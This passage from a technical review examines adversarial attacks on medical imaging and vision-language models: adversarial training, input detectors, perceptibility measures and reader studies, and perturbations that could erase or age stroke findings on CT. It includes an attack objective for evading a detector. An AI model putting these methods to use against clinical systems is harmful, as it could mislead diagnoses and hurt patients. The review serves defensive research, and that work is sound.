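| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.429 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.827 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

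On kidney slides, the adversarially trained ResNet did better under attack than the transformer with either kind of training. Changing the training therefore helped more than changing the architecture. The stomach model's AUC rose from zero to only slightly above chance.

The team also tried dual batch normalization, which Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. It rescales the features of clean and attacked images separately, so that the attacked images do not distort the statistics for the clean ones. In the kidney task, it protected well, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

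Adversarial training may not protect against other kinds of attack. AdvDrop removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise within an epsilon-ball. At its strongest setting, it succeeded on 55.8% of tiles with the ordinary ResNet and 75.8% with the adversarially trained one. The success rate was also higher for the adversarially trained transformer (64.4%, compared with 45.1% for the ordinary one), but lower for the adversarially trained BiT (51.6%, compared with 70.0%).

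Joel and colleagues mixed normal and attacked images half and half. At ε = 0.002, adversarial training raised accuracy from 26.9% to 67.7% for CT, from 27.7% to 63.4% for mammography and from 24.3% to 87.2% for MRI. The benefit shrank as the test ε grew. A very small training ε gave little protection, and above a certain size the model stopped learning and did badly on clean images as well.

### SafeMed-R1 and medical vision-language models

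Newer medical systems answer questions about an image in words. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on such vision-language models, using about 89,000 questions on eight types of image, from CT to microscopy. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available model: one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first.

The reasoning version adds reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a second model scores the reasoning, and training favours responses that score above the group's average. In the adversarial version, PGD searches for perturbations that lower the expected score.

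| Accuracy | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Direct answers, adversarial fine-tuning | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Reasoning first, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning first, adversarial fine-tuning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

The models process images with a vision transformer, so that architecture did not protect them from the attacks after ordinary fine-tuning. The study did not include a convolutional network for comparison.

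The attack was probably too weak for 84.5% to be a sound estimate of robust accuracy. During training, it used ε = 0.01 and five steps of 0.002. These steps add up to exactly ε, so if the attack starts from the original image, a value reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. The training settings also apply the perturbation to the input embeddings (the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input), although the equations describe a change to the image. A bound on embeddings does not correspond to a fixed change in grey levels. Pramana and colleagues report neither ε nor the number of steps for the attack used in testing.

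The results also suggest that the attack was weak. Without any medical fine-tuning or defence, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 59.5% under PGD, and that of MedGemma-4B, a medical model, from 68.8% to 54.4%. A strong white-box attack with a reasonable ε should do much more damage to an undefended model. Even the 25% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning is what random guessing would give on four-option questions, whereas a fully successful attack would push accuracy towards zero.

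The reasoning version did about two points better under attack. Pramana and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning helps the model recover from misleading visual cues, but the reasoning version may instead be harder to attack, because choosing one word after another has no useful derivative, which can mask the gradient. They acknowledge that they tried only PGD and no attacks aimed at the reasoning. They also describe randomized smoothing, which guarantees a stable answer within an L2 ball by adding random noise many times and taking the most common answer, but they report no guaranteed radii.

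Adversarial fine-tuning clearly helped against the attack tested, but training took 192 hours per image type instead of 144, and the direct-answer model made about 27 more mistakes per 1,000 questions on unaltered images. Its accuracy under attack rose by 56 percentage points, so average accuracy improves only if attackers alter more than about 4.5% of the images. Below that rate, the defence adds more errors for patients with unaltered images than it prevents for patients with altered ones. A simple average may be the wrong measure if attackers choose the cases where an error does most harm, but it puts numbers on the ethical trade-off that Finlayson and colleagues raised in 2018.

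### Detecting attacked images

A hospital could also leave the diagnostic model alone and screen its inputs. Ma and colleagues found this surprisingly easy. One of their detectors uses kernel density, which measures how closely an image resembles the training images of its predicted class k, as the model represents them:

$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

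z(x) is the list of numbers that the model computes for image x, X_k is the set of training images in class k, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. An image far from all the training examples scores close to zero. This detector separated attacked from normal images with an AUC above 0.99 for every attack and disease. A detector based directly on the model's internal features had an AUC above 0.98. On photographs, similar detectors often have AUCs below 0.80 against some attacks.

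According to Ma and colleagues, the attack's disturbance stands out more in a medical image than in a photograph because of where it acts. The network represents a medical image by a simple pattern in a small region, often around the lesion, while the attack disturbs areas all over the image. In a photograph, the normal pattern already fills much of the representation and hides the disturbance.

They also report that a detector trained on one attack recognised the others perfectly. But the training and test data came from the same images, so the detector only had to recognise new perturbations of images whose normal versions it had already been trained on. This is easier than screening new patients.

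A more basic objection concerns attackers who know about the detector. They can include it in the search:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

where D is the detector's score for "attacked" and λ sets how much weight evasion gets. The projection and the epsilon bound stay the same. Ma and colleagues did not test their detectors this way, so the AUC above 0.98 applies to attackers who ignore the detector. They themselves expect that attacks concentrated on the diseased region might fool both the model and the detector.

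Very small perturbations are harder to detect even without such an attacker. In their 2023 comparison of five detectors, Joel and colleagues found that the best one distinguished normal from PGD-attacked images with 100% accuracy for CT and mammography and 90% for MRI at ε = 0.004. Detection got worse at smaller ε. Training the detector on smaller perturbations helped until the differences between normal and attacked images became too slight to learn. The weaker attacks also reduced the diagnostic model's accuracy less.

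The study then compared detection against adversarial training on test sets that mixed normal images with attacked copies. The attack was closely related to PGD, again with ε = 0.004.

| Accuracy | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

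Neither defence was best for every type of scan, and combining them helped only for CT. Their accuracy figures also measure different things, because an adversarially trained model diagnoses every image, while the detector removes the images it flags. The accuracy figure for detection excludes the attacked images that the detector caught, which a doctor still has to read.

False alarms add to the staff's workload. Suppose a detector catches every attacked image and wrongly flags 1% of unattacked ones. If one image in 10,000 is attacked, staff will examine about 100 unattacked images for each attacked one. The AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

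## When can people see a perturbation that stays inside the ball?

A doctor, as well as a detector, may check an attacked scan. Whether the doctor notices a change within epsilon depends on the change's pattern, the anatomy around it and the screen. Many papers call their perturbations imperceptible, but few include a test of whether people can see them.

### Equal norms, different pictures

Three different perturbations of a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale image can all reach the bound of ε = 8 grey levels. The first brightens every pixel by 8. The second brightens every other column by 8 and darkens the rest by 8. The third brightens the left half by 8 and darkens the right half by 8. If no pixel is clipped at black or white, all three have an L-infinity norm of 8 and an L2 norm of 1,792.

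They also have the same peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of image quality in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255\sqrt{n}}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

MSE is the average squared change per pixel, and n is the number of pixels. Here the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 dB. In the second form, PSNR depends on the perturbation only through its L2 norm, so two perturbations of the same image with the same L2 norm have the same PSNR.

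The first perturbation looks like a slightly brighter screen. Moving the centre of a 400 HU abdominal CT window by 12.5 HU has the same effect, and a radiologist would probably not notice the change without the original for comparison. The third creates a 16-level edge down the middle of the image, which would be obvious in any smooth region.

The eye responds mainly to contrast, the difference between an area and its surroundings. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) describes a standard demonstration in which a grey disk sits inside a ring, and a lighter ring is expected to make the disk look darker. A norm doesn't depend on the surroundings, so a change of 8 levels counts the same everywhere.

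How easily people see the striped perturbation depends on its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. The eye is most sensitive to patterns with a few cycles per degree and much less sensitive to finer ones. On a screen with pixels 0.2 mm wide, viewed from 60 cm, stripes one pixel wide have about 26 cycles per degree. If the viewer enlarges the image four times, the same stripes have about 6.5 cycles per degree and are much easier to see, although the stored pixel values have not changed.

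Texture can also hide a perturbation, an effect called masking. Irregular noise of 8 levels is harder to see among the fine lines of spongy bone than in an evenly grey area. An L-infinity bound allows the same maximum change in both areas, so the noise may be invisible in one part of a scan and obvious in another.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether closeness in a norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike.

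A photograph can look much the same after a change that takes it outside the ball. A slight rotation or shift, for instance, changes almost every pixel value. In two images from CIFAR-10, such changes altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, and at least one value by 87% of the full range. Shifting a scan by one pixel can also change pixel values sharply along the edge between bone and lung.

To test whether a small distance is enough to make two images look alike, Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 participants, who each labeled 25 images by choosing from ten options. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw attacked images made to resemble the originals, and a third saw images within a similar distance of the originals but made to mislead people as well as the model. For the L-infinity test, they ran PGD with ε = 0.1 and adjusted the image after each step to raise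 its similarity score for the second group and lower it for the third.

| Images and distance | Unaltered | Made to look similar | Made to look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, about 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L-infinity test, participants correctly labelled some images 79% of the time on average and others only 36% of the time, even though all the images were within the same bound.

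These limits are larger than usual. An ε of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, more than three times the usual 8, and the L2 distance is 12 times the typical 0.5. The photographs were also thumbnails. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people. But they asked people what the picture showed, not whether anything looked wrong. Someone can see heavy noise and still recognise a horse, so the accuracy figures probably understate how many people saw the change.

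The choice of norm also matters. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits and found that two different digits can be closer in L1 and L2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. A 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2, but at least one pixel differed by 0.996 of the full range, so they were far apart in L-infinity. *The differential geometry of perceptual similarity* (2017) argues more broadly that human judgments of similarity fit none of the standard distances and depend partly on who is looking.

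### The same epsilon on three kinds of medical image

Bortsova and colleagues studied transfer attacks on medical images and examined how visible the perturbations were. Their models detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and cancer spread in microscope images of lymph nodes. They ran PGD for 20 steps of 0.01, with ε up to 0.06 on their scale from −1 to 1.

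As a control, they moved each perturbation's values to random positions. This shuffling keeps every norm and the PSNR the same but destroys the pattern aimed at the model. The table gives AUCs averaged over two network architectures.

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Shuffled noise, ε = 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
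| PGD, ε = 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled noise, ε = 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Appearance at ε = 0.02 | almost imperceptible | visible but subtle | almost imperceptible |

The perturbation was visible on chest X-rays at ε = 0.02, or about 2.6 grey levels, but became noticeable in the other two kinds of image only at higher ε. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that differences in colour, evenness, contrast and resolution could explain this. They chose 0.02 because it was the largest value that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image.

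The observers were the paper's three first authors, who compared a subset of the images side by side with the originals. Small differences are easier to find this way than in practice, where a doctor has no original. But the observers knew what they were looking for and had an interest in the result, and the paper does not report how often they agreed. They say the best test would be a blinded study with medical experts.

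Attackers may need a more visible perturbation when they know less about the target model. Ma and colleagues found that tiny perturbations were enough in white-box attacks, but in Bortsova and colleagues' transfer attacks, perturbations became visible before they were highly effective.

At ε = 0.02, this trade-off depended on the models' starting weights and on whether the target and substitute were trained on the same patients. When the two models had the same architecture and had both started from a network trained on photographs, the attacks cut the retinal AUC from 0.94 to 0. When both had started from random weights, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Chest X-rays showed a smaller effect in the same direction, and lymph-node images showed the reverse. Training the substitute on different patients also weakened the attacks. With random starting weights, it raised the AUC under attack from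 0.41 to 0.67 on lymph-node images and from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal images.

### How SSIM works, and where it misleads

Researchers often use an automatic score in place of human observers. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images through a small sliding window, commonly 11 by 11 pixels. At each position it computes

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

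where μ is the average pixel value in the window, σ² the variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two images. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. For grey levels from 0 to 255, the usual constants are C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5, which keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. The final score is the average over all positions, and identical images score 1.

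Unlike PSNR, SSIM gives different scores to the perturbations described above. In an area with an average grey level of 100, brightening every pixel by 8 gives a score of 0.997. A pattern of plus or minus 8 that is unrelated to the anatomy scores much lower, and its score depends on the texture underneath.

| Standard deviation of the original in the window | SSIM after a ±8 pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 0.48 |
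| 10 grey levels | 0.80 |
| 20 grey levels | 0.93 |
| 30 grey levels | 0.97 |

SSIM therefore imitates masking to some extent, but it has no information about viewing distance, zoom or the purpose of the image.

For CT, SSIM depends on the display window. For a pattern of ±12.5 HU over uniform tissue, SSIM is about 0.99 when the grey scale covers the whole 12-bit range, 0.48 in the abdominal window and below 0.04 in the brain window. The full-range score alone is therefore a poor guide to what a radiologist would see in the brain window.

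Averaging SSIM over an image can also hide a local change. A 10 by 10 pixel spot affects about 400 of the 50,176 window positions in a 224 by 224 image. Even if SSIM fell to zero at all of them, the average would still be about 0.992. In an empty background, SSIM can instead exaggerate a change. Clipping turns a ±8 pattern on pure black into a mixture of 0 and 8. The result scores about 0.23, although both levels look almost black on an ordinary office screen.

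Examples from Sharif and colleagues show that a high similarity score does not guarantee that two pictures look alike. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face. Adding uniform noise to the original pictures gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87. A slightly rotated picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original.

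Bortsova and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on an SSIM value above which a change is invisible. In *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) nevertheless used a threshold of 0.85 to ensure that altered chest X-rays looked unchanged, without testing this on readers. Their paper gives the threshold as a minimum in one place and a maximum in another. They considered alterations that included 5 to 20 arrows drawn on the image and noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 grey levels. Anyone can see the arrows, but they can leave SSIM high because they cover little of the image.

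### LPIPS

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) uses versions based on AlexNet and VGG16, two networks trained to classify photographs. At each position in several layers, the program scales the network's list of feature values to length 1. It then computes

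$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l \odot (z_{l,h,w}-z'_{l,h,w})\big\|_2^2$$

Here z and z′ are the scaled features of the two images, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, and w_l contains the feature weights. The result is zero when the features match and grows as they differ more.

LPIPS uses weights fitted to human judgments from the BAPPS dataset, which contains about 484,000 judgments according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). In the main BAPPS task, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. In another task, they judged whether a patch and its distorted version looked the same, which more directly tests whether people can see a perturbation.

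The human judgments behind LPIPS came from patches of ordinary pictures, so they do not show what a radiologist notices on a scan. Its feature networks learned from colour photographs, not greyscale scans. LPIPS averages over positions, as SSIM does, so a small change near a lesion can have little effect on the score. Scaling the features to length 1 may discard some information about how strong a faint shadow is. Because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, an attacker can use its gradient to search for images that score well.

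When an attack optimises a similarity score, a high score is weaker evidence that people can't see the perturbation. Sharif and colleagues raised the similarity score SSIM after every PGD step for one group of images, but people still labelled those images less accurately than the originals.

### Does a successful attack have to look worse?

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* compared attack success with PSNR, SSIM and L2 size across 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and ε. The three image measures were strongly correlated with each other (−0.96 between SSIM and L2 size), but attack success was almost uncorrelated with any of them (−0.11 with SSIM). Raising ε from 2/255 to 32/255 increased the success of transfer attacks on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

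The perfect negative rank correlation the study reports between PSNR and L2 size follows from the definitions, because PSNR always falls as L2 size rises. The weak link with success probably comes from the choice of models, which were trained on photographs and not trained further on the medical images. The study counted an attack as successful whenever the model's answer was wrong after the perturbation, and a model that has not been trained on the medical labels will be wrong most of the time even without an attack.

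The results of Bortsova and colleagues are more informative here because their models had learned the medical tasks. The AUC under PGD fell with every increase in ε, so a stronger attack required a larger and generally more visible change. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* is still right that attack success and appearance need to be measured separately. It describes 2/255 as near-imperceptible and 32/255 as clearly visible, but no human readers tested either description.

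### Three medical interns rate attacked scans

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, asked people with medical training about the visibility of such perturbations. The attack targeted vision-language models and altered only the background of each scan, changing up to ten square patches outside the diagnostic region marked by a segmentation program. PGD computed the changes on substitute models in 300 steps of 1/255, with ε = 16/255.

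Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 cases per type of scan for each of three attacks. They used a five-point scale for image quality, where 1 meant artefacts so severe that diagnosis was impossible, 3 meant noticeable changes in an image they could still interpret, and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. The new attack averaged 3.5, and the two older ones averaged 3.1 and 1.5.

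The average score of 3.5 is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable", although Ghosh and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible. That average could also come from three-quarters of the images scoring 3 and the rest scoring 5, in which case most of the images would have had noticeable changes. The interns rated quality relative to the original, so their scores don't measure how many altered scans a doctor would spot without the original for comparison.

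An automatic image similarity score based on a medical image network ranked the three attacks in the same order as the interns, at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.59, but three attacks are too few to validate the score. Smaller ε raised similarity but weakened the attack. On one model, Qwen2.5-VL, reducing ε from 16/255 to 4/255 raised similarity from 0.85 to 0.92, while a language model's rating of how far the diagnosis had been misdirected fell from 0.74 to 0.43.

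A perturbation confined to the background leaves the pixels that show the disease unchanged, but it may still be visible, because a smooth background has little texture to mask noise. Doctors may overlook it because they are looking elsewhere, so it makes sense to test whether they notice it during a normal diagnostic reading as well as when they are asked to search for artefacts.

### Invisible according to whom?

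Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) report in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* that a one-step attack with ε = 0.021 cut a chest X-ray model's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% on 150 images. They call the change imperceptible to the human eye. This ε was the first nonzero value of 15 evenly spaced from 0 to 0.3, so they did not choose it by testing visibility. They based the claim of imperceptibility on visual inspection of examples and did not run a reader study.

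Gabriel and Yusuf describe their ε as 2.1% of the full intensity range, which looks almost the same as the 0.02 at which Bortsova and colleagues could already see changes on chest X-rays. But the two values may be on different scales. Gabriel and Yusuf normalized the images by dividing by standard deviations of about 0.225, and their paper does not make clear whether the limit applied before or after that step.

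| Study | ε as stated | Grey levels | Judgment of appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bortsova and colleagues | 0.02 on −1 to 1 | 2.6 | Visible but subtle on chest X-rays |
| Gabriel and Yusuf, limit before normalization | 0.021 | 5.4 | Imperceptible |
| Gabriel and Yusuf, limit after normalization | 0.021 | 1.2 | Imperceptible |

If the limit applied before normalization, the supposedly invisible change was twice as large as one that other researchers could see on the same kind of image. If it applied after normalization, the change was less than half as large, and it is plausible that people couldn't see it.

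Gabriel and Yusuf also argue that scanner differences and JPEG compression change images about as much as an attack does, so clinical systems may already be failing in routine use. The shuffled-noise test is evidence against this, because noise of the same size as an attack, but without its pattern, barely affected Bortsova and colleagues' chest X-ray model. Scanner differences could still harm a model, but we can't infer that from their size alone.

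A reader test can also measure whether a perturbation changes the diagnosis when the paper's claim is that people can't see it. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked a model that finds tumour cells in breast tissue and called the changes imperceptible to both lay people and pathologists. One pathologist, blind to the correct labels, examined 20 tumour patches and their attacked versions in two sets. The pathologist found tumour in 17 originals and 18 attacked patches in one set, and in 18 of each in the other.

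This suggests the attack did not affect the pathologist's decision, but Foote and colleagues did not ask whether any image looked altered. Every patch in the test contained tumour, so a reader who always answered "tumour" would have scored 20 out of 20. Their claim that the changes are invisible is more convincing for their smallest attacks. These fooled the model with a limit of half a grey level, the smallest change that can alter a stored pixel after rounding.

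### Designing a reader study

A useful study has to test separately whether readers can see any difference when comparing an altered image with its original, and whether a doctor judging a single image would become suspicious in practice, when no original is available. In the second test, no reader should see both versions of the same scan.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) is a good model for testing whether people can see alterations, although its alterations had no epsilon bound. A neural network had inserted or removed signs of cancer in mammograms. Five breast-imaging specialists first looked at 100 real images to get used to the reduced resolution. In a later session, they judged 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They did not know how many were altered and could not return to earlier images.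 Across the study, they spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images.

Such detection rates mean little without the false alarm rate. In one session, the readers did not know that all the mammograms were real, and one specialist recognised only 60% of them as real. A study should therefore include unaltered images and report both missed alterations and false alarms. If readers rate their confidence that each image is altered, the researchers can compute an AUC, where 0.5 means that the readers cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones.

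What readers have been told about the alterations also affects whether they notice them. Zhou and colleagues retested their five specialists after showing them pairs of real and altered images and the differences between each pair. Two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real images. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) also tested readers in two stages. Three radiologists read one set of images without knowing the study's purpose, then a second set after learning which artefacts to expect. Testing both conditions shows whether a hospital could train staff to notice an attack.

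A test of whether people can see a perturbation should show scans as radiologists see them in clinical work. Readers need a calibrated medical monitor, the original file format and freedom to zoom and adjust the intensity window, since each can reveal noise that isn't visible in a small figure in a paper. If the attack changes only a smaller copy of the scan, the researchers should say so and not treat the copy's appearance as evidence about the full-size scan. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists chose their own equipment and techniques to read 720 mammography exams from which the researchers had filtered fine detail.

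That study also gave each radiologist a different strength of filter for the same exam. A visibility study could rotate ε among readers in the same way, to cover many strengths without showing anyone the same scan twice. Plotting detection against ε for each type of scan would give a visibility threshold for each type, rather than a single yes-or-no answer. Including shuffled noise would show whether readers notice the attack's particular pattern or just noise of that size.

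Several readers are necessary because people differ. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* notes substantial individual differences even in judgments of a plain disk and ring. A test with one doctor, like that of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, cannot measure these differences. The number of images also matters. If half of 100 images are altered, a reader who guesses will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so a score of 55 could come from guessing or from a slight ability to see the perturbation.

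## Can a change inside the ball alter the diagnosis the image supports?

A perturbation that no reader notices may still have removed or added a finding. Whether this can happen within epsilon depends on how much the finding differs from the tissue around it. Some strokes differ from normal brain on CT by less than a typical epsilon allows, so the ball around such a scan contains images without the stroke. PGD is unlikely to produce those images when it attacks an ordinary model, but it is more likely to change features that people use when it attacks an adversarially trained one.

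### The assumption about labels

A robustness test keeps the original label for every image in the ball and counts any other answer as an error. This is fair only if no image in the ball deserves a different label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the assumption down. They use an oracle O, which gives each image its true label, or a "garbage" label if the image shows nothing recognisable. A bounded attack then assumes

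$$O(x+\delta)=O(x)\quad\text{whenever } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

For handwritten digits, the majority opinion of several people can stand in for the oracle. Scans are more complicated because editing a file does not change the patient's disease, but it can change the diagnosis the image supports. The assumption is about that diagnosis, which is all a model or a radiologist can get from the pixels.

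For each image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the diagnosis the image supports. If ε is below ε*(x), no change inside the ball alters that diagnosis. But nobody can compute ε*(x) without an oracle that gives the correct diagnosis for any perturbed image, so testers tend to choose ε by convention or by how the images look.

### Overlapping balls

Suppose two images, a and b, have different correct labels and differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. Their midpoint, (a + b)/2, differs from each of them by at most ε, so it lies in both balls. A model can give the midpoint only one label, which must be wrong in at least one ball, so no model can be correct throughout both. On a test set made up entirely of such pairs, robust accuracy could not exceed 50%.

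Real test sets probably contain few such pairs, since scans of two patients nearly always differ by far more than 2ε somewhere. The greater concern is the same patient's scan without the lesion, which the test set does not include. A model can therefore score well on a robustness test even when ε is too large for the task. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point about handwritten digits: the standard dataset contains only neat, centred examples, so it leaves out the ambiguous ones.

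### A lesion 5 HU darker than its surroundings

In a CT scan shown with a 400 HU window, an ε of 8/255 lets each pixel change by about 12.5 HU. If a square lesion of 20 by 20 pixels is 5 HU darker than the tissue around it, adding 5 HU to each of its 400 pixels erases it. The noise, which has a standard deviation of 10 HU in each pixel, stays the same. This uses 40% of the allowed change, and an attacker who used all of it could make the same area 7.5 HU brighter than its surroundings.

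The lesion may seem too faint to matter, since it differs from its surroundings by less than the noise. But a reader sees all 400 pixels together. *Image quality comparison between a phase-contrast synchrotron radiation breast CT* gives a signal-to-noise ratio that takes size into account:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{contrast}}{\text{noise}}\times\sqrt{N} = \frac{5}{10}\times\sqrt{400} = 10 .$$

N is the number of pixels in the lesion, here 400. Averaging that many independent noise values reduces their standard deviation from 10 HU to 0.5 HU. The lesion is 5 HU darker than its surroundings, which is ten times the reduced standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, the Rose criterion, people can detect an object if this ratio is at least 5, so the lesion should be easy to see.

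The calculation assumes that the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in its neighbours. *A minimum SNR criterion for computed tomography object detection* states that the Rose criterion has limited validity in CT because the noise is correlated. If every block of four neighbouring pixels shared one noise value, the lesion would contain only 100 independent values and the ratio would fall to 5.

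The scans with and without the lesion differ by 5 HU, so their balls overlap once ε reaches 2.5 HU, or 1.6 grey levels in this window. A change of 2.5 HU halves the contrast and lowers the ratio from 10 to the threshold of 5.

Using the L2 norm does not solve the problem. Erasing the lesion means changing its 400 pixels by 5 HU each, which is an L2 change of 5 × √400, or 100 HU. In a scan of 512 by 512 pixels, a ball small enough to exclude that change would limit a uniform change across the scan to less than 0.2 HU per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues expect this conflict in any dataset with small objects, because a small L2 change is enough to cover a small object.

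### Early strokes on CT

Several radiology studies report findings about as faint as this. When a stroke blocks blood flow to part of the brain, the affected tissue takes up water and gradually darkens on CT. In *Assessing Brain Tissue Viability on Nonenhanced Computed Tomography After Ischemic Stroke*, Alzahrani, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this darkening in 142 patients. The penumbra, which is short of blood but may still recover, averaged 34.7 HU, compared with 37.3 HU at the same place on the healthy side. The core, where the damage is irreversible, averaged 29.6 HU, compared with 37.5 HU on the healthy side.

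Other studies found contrasts of similar size. *Dual-Energy Computed Tomography in Stroke Imaging* reports a mean difference of 5 HU on standard images after doctors had removed the clot, and *Feasibility of CT attenuation values in distinguishing acute ischemic stroke* reports 8.7 HU for acute strokes. The table shows how large ε must be, in grey levels, to erase each average contrast.

| Finding | Contrast in HU | 80 HU brain window | 400 HU window | 4,096 HU range |
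|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penumbra | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Stroke after clot removal | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Core | 7.9 | 25 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Acute stroke | 8.7 | 28 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

An ε of 8 grey levels can erase all four if the program uses the 400 HU window or the full range. In the brain window, it almost erases the average penumbra but leaves most of the core's contrast. For a model that reads the full range, even an ε of one grey level is too large.

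Readers can usually see the core on plain CT. In Alzahrani and colleagues' study, only 13 of 155 core regions looked normal. The reviewers could narrow the display window to 30 or 40 HU, and a contrast of 7.9 HU spans about 50 grey levels in a 40 HU window.

A perturbation can also change the diagnosis without erasing the stroke. Brightening an average core region by about 5 HU would give it the average value of penumbra, so tissue beyond rescue would look as if treatment might save it. An even smaller change can alter the estimated age of the stroke. Mair, Alzahrani and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and diagnostic accuracy of using brain attenuation changes on CT*, estimated this age by dividing the brightness of the affected tissue by that of the healthy side. On their fitted curve, the ratio falls from 0.86 at three hours to 0.79 at six, a difference of about 2 HU when healthy tissue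 is at their average of 30.8 HU. The European licence for alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, set a treatment limit of 4.5 hours, which falls between those times.

Mair and colleagues note that strokes are often invisible to the naked eye in the first few hours. Erasing such a stroke from the image would change what a measurement or a model could detect, but it might not change what a radiologist would report.

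Other signs of stroke are harder to hide. Swelling, for example, can flatten the fluid-filled grooves on the brain's surface. To redraw a groove, an attacker would have to darken tissue from about 37 HU to nearly 0 HU, the value for water. The same ε can therefore be large enough to hide one sign of a disease but too small to hide another.

### When the label changes and the model does not

An invariance-based adversarial example changes an image's correct label but not the model's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case. A model for handwritten digits first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most pixels in these digits are close to 0 or 1, so the model withstands almost any change smaller than 0.5.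 But this step also erases strokes drawn in grey just below the cut-off. If such strokes are added to a 1, people may read a 4, while the model still processes the original 1.

In a later paper, the same five researchers, Tramèr and colleagues, tested how often a change inside the ball alters the label people give a digit. For each of 100 digits, a program searched the training set for digits with other labels, shifted and rotated them slightly, and chose a close match. It then moved each pixel of the original towards the match by up to ε. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit.

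| Images | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Program, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

At ε = 0.4, the program succeeded 37% of the time and the person more than twice as often, so the ball contains many more label changes than the program's weak search found.

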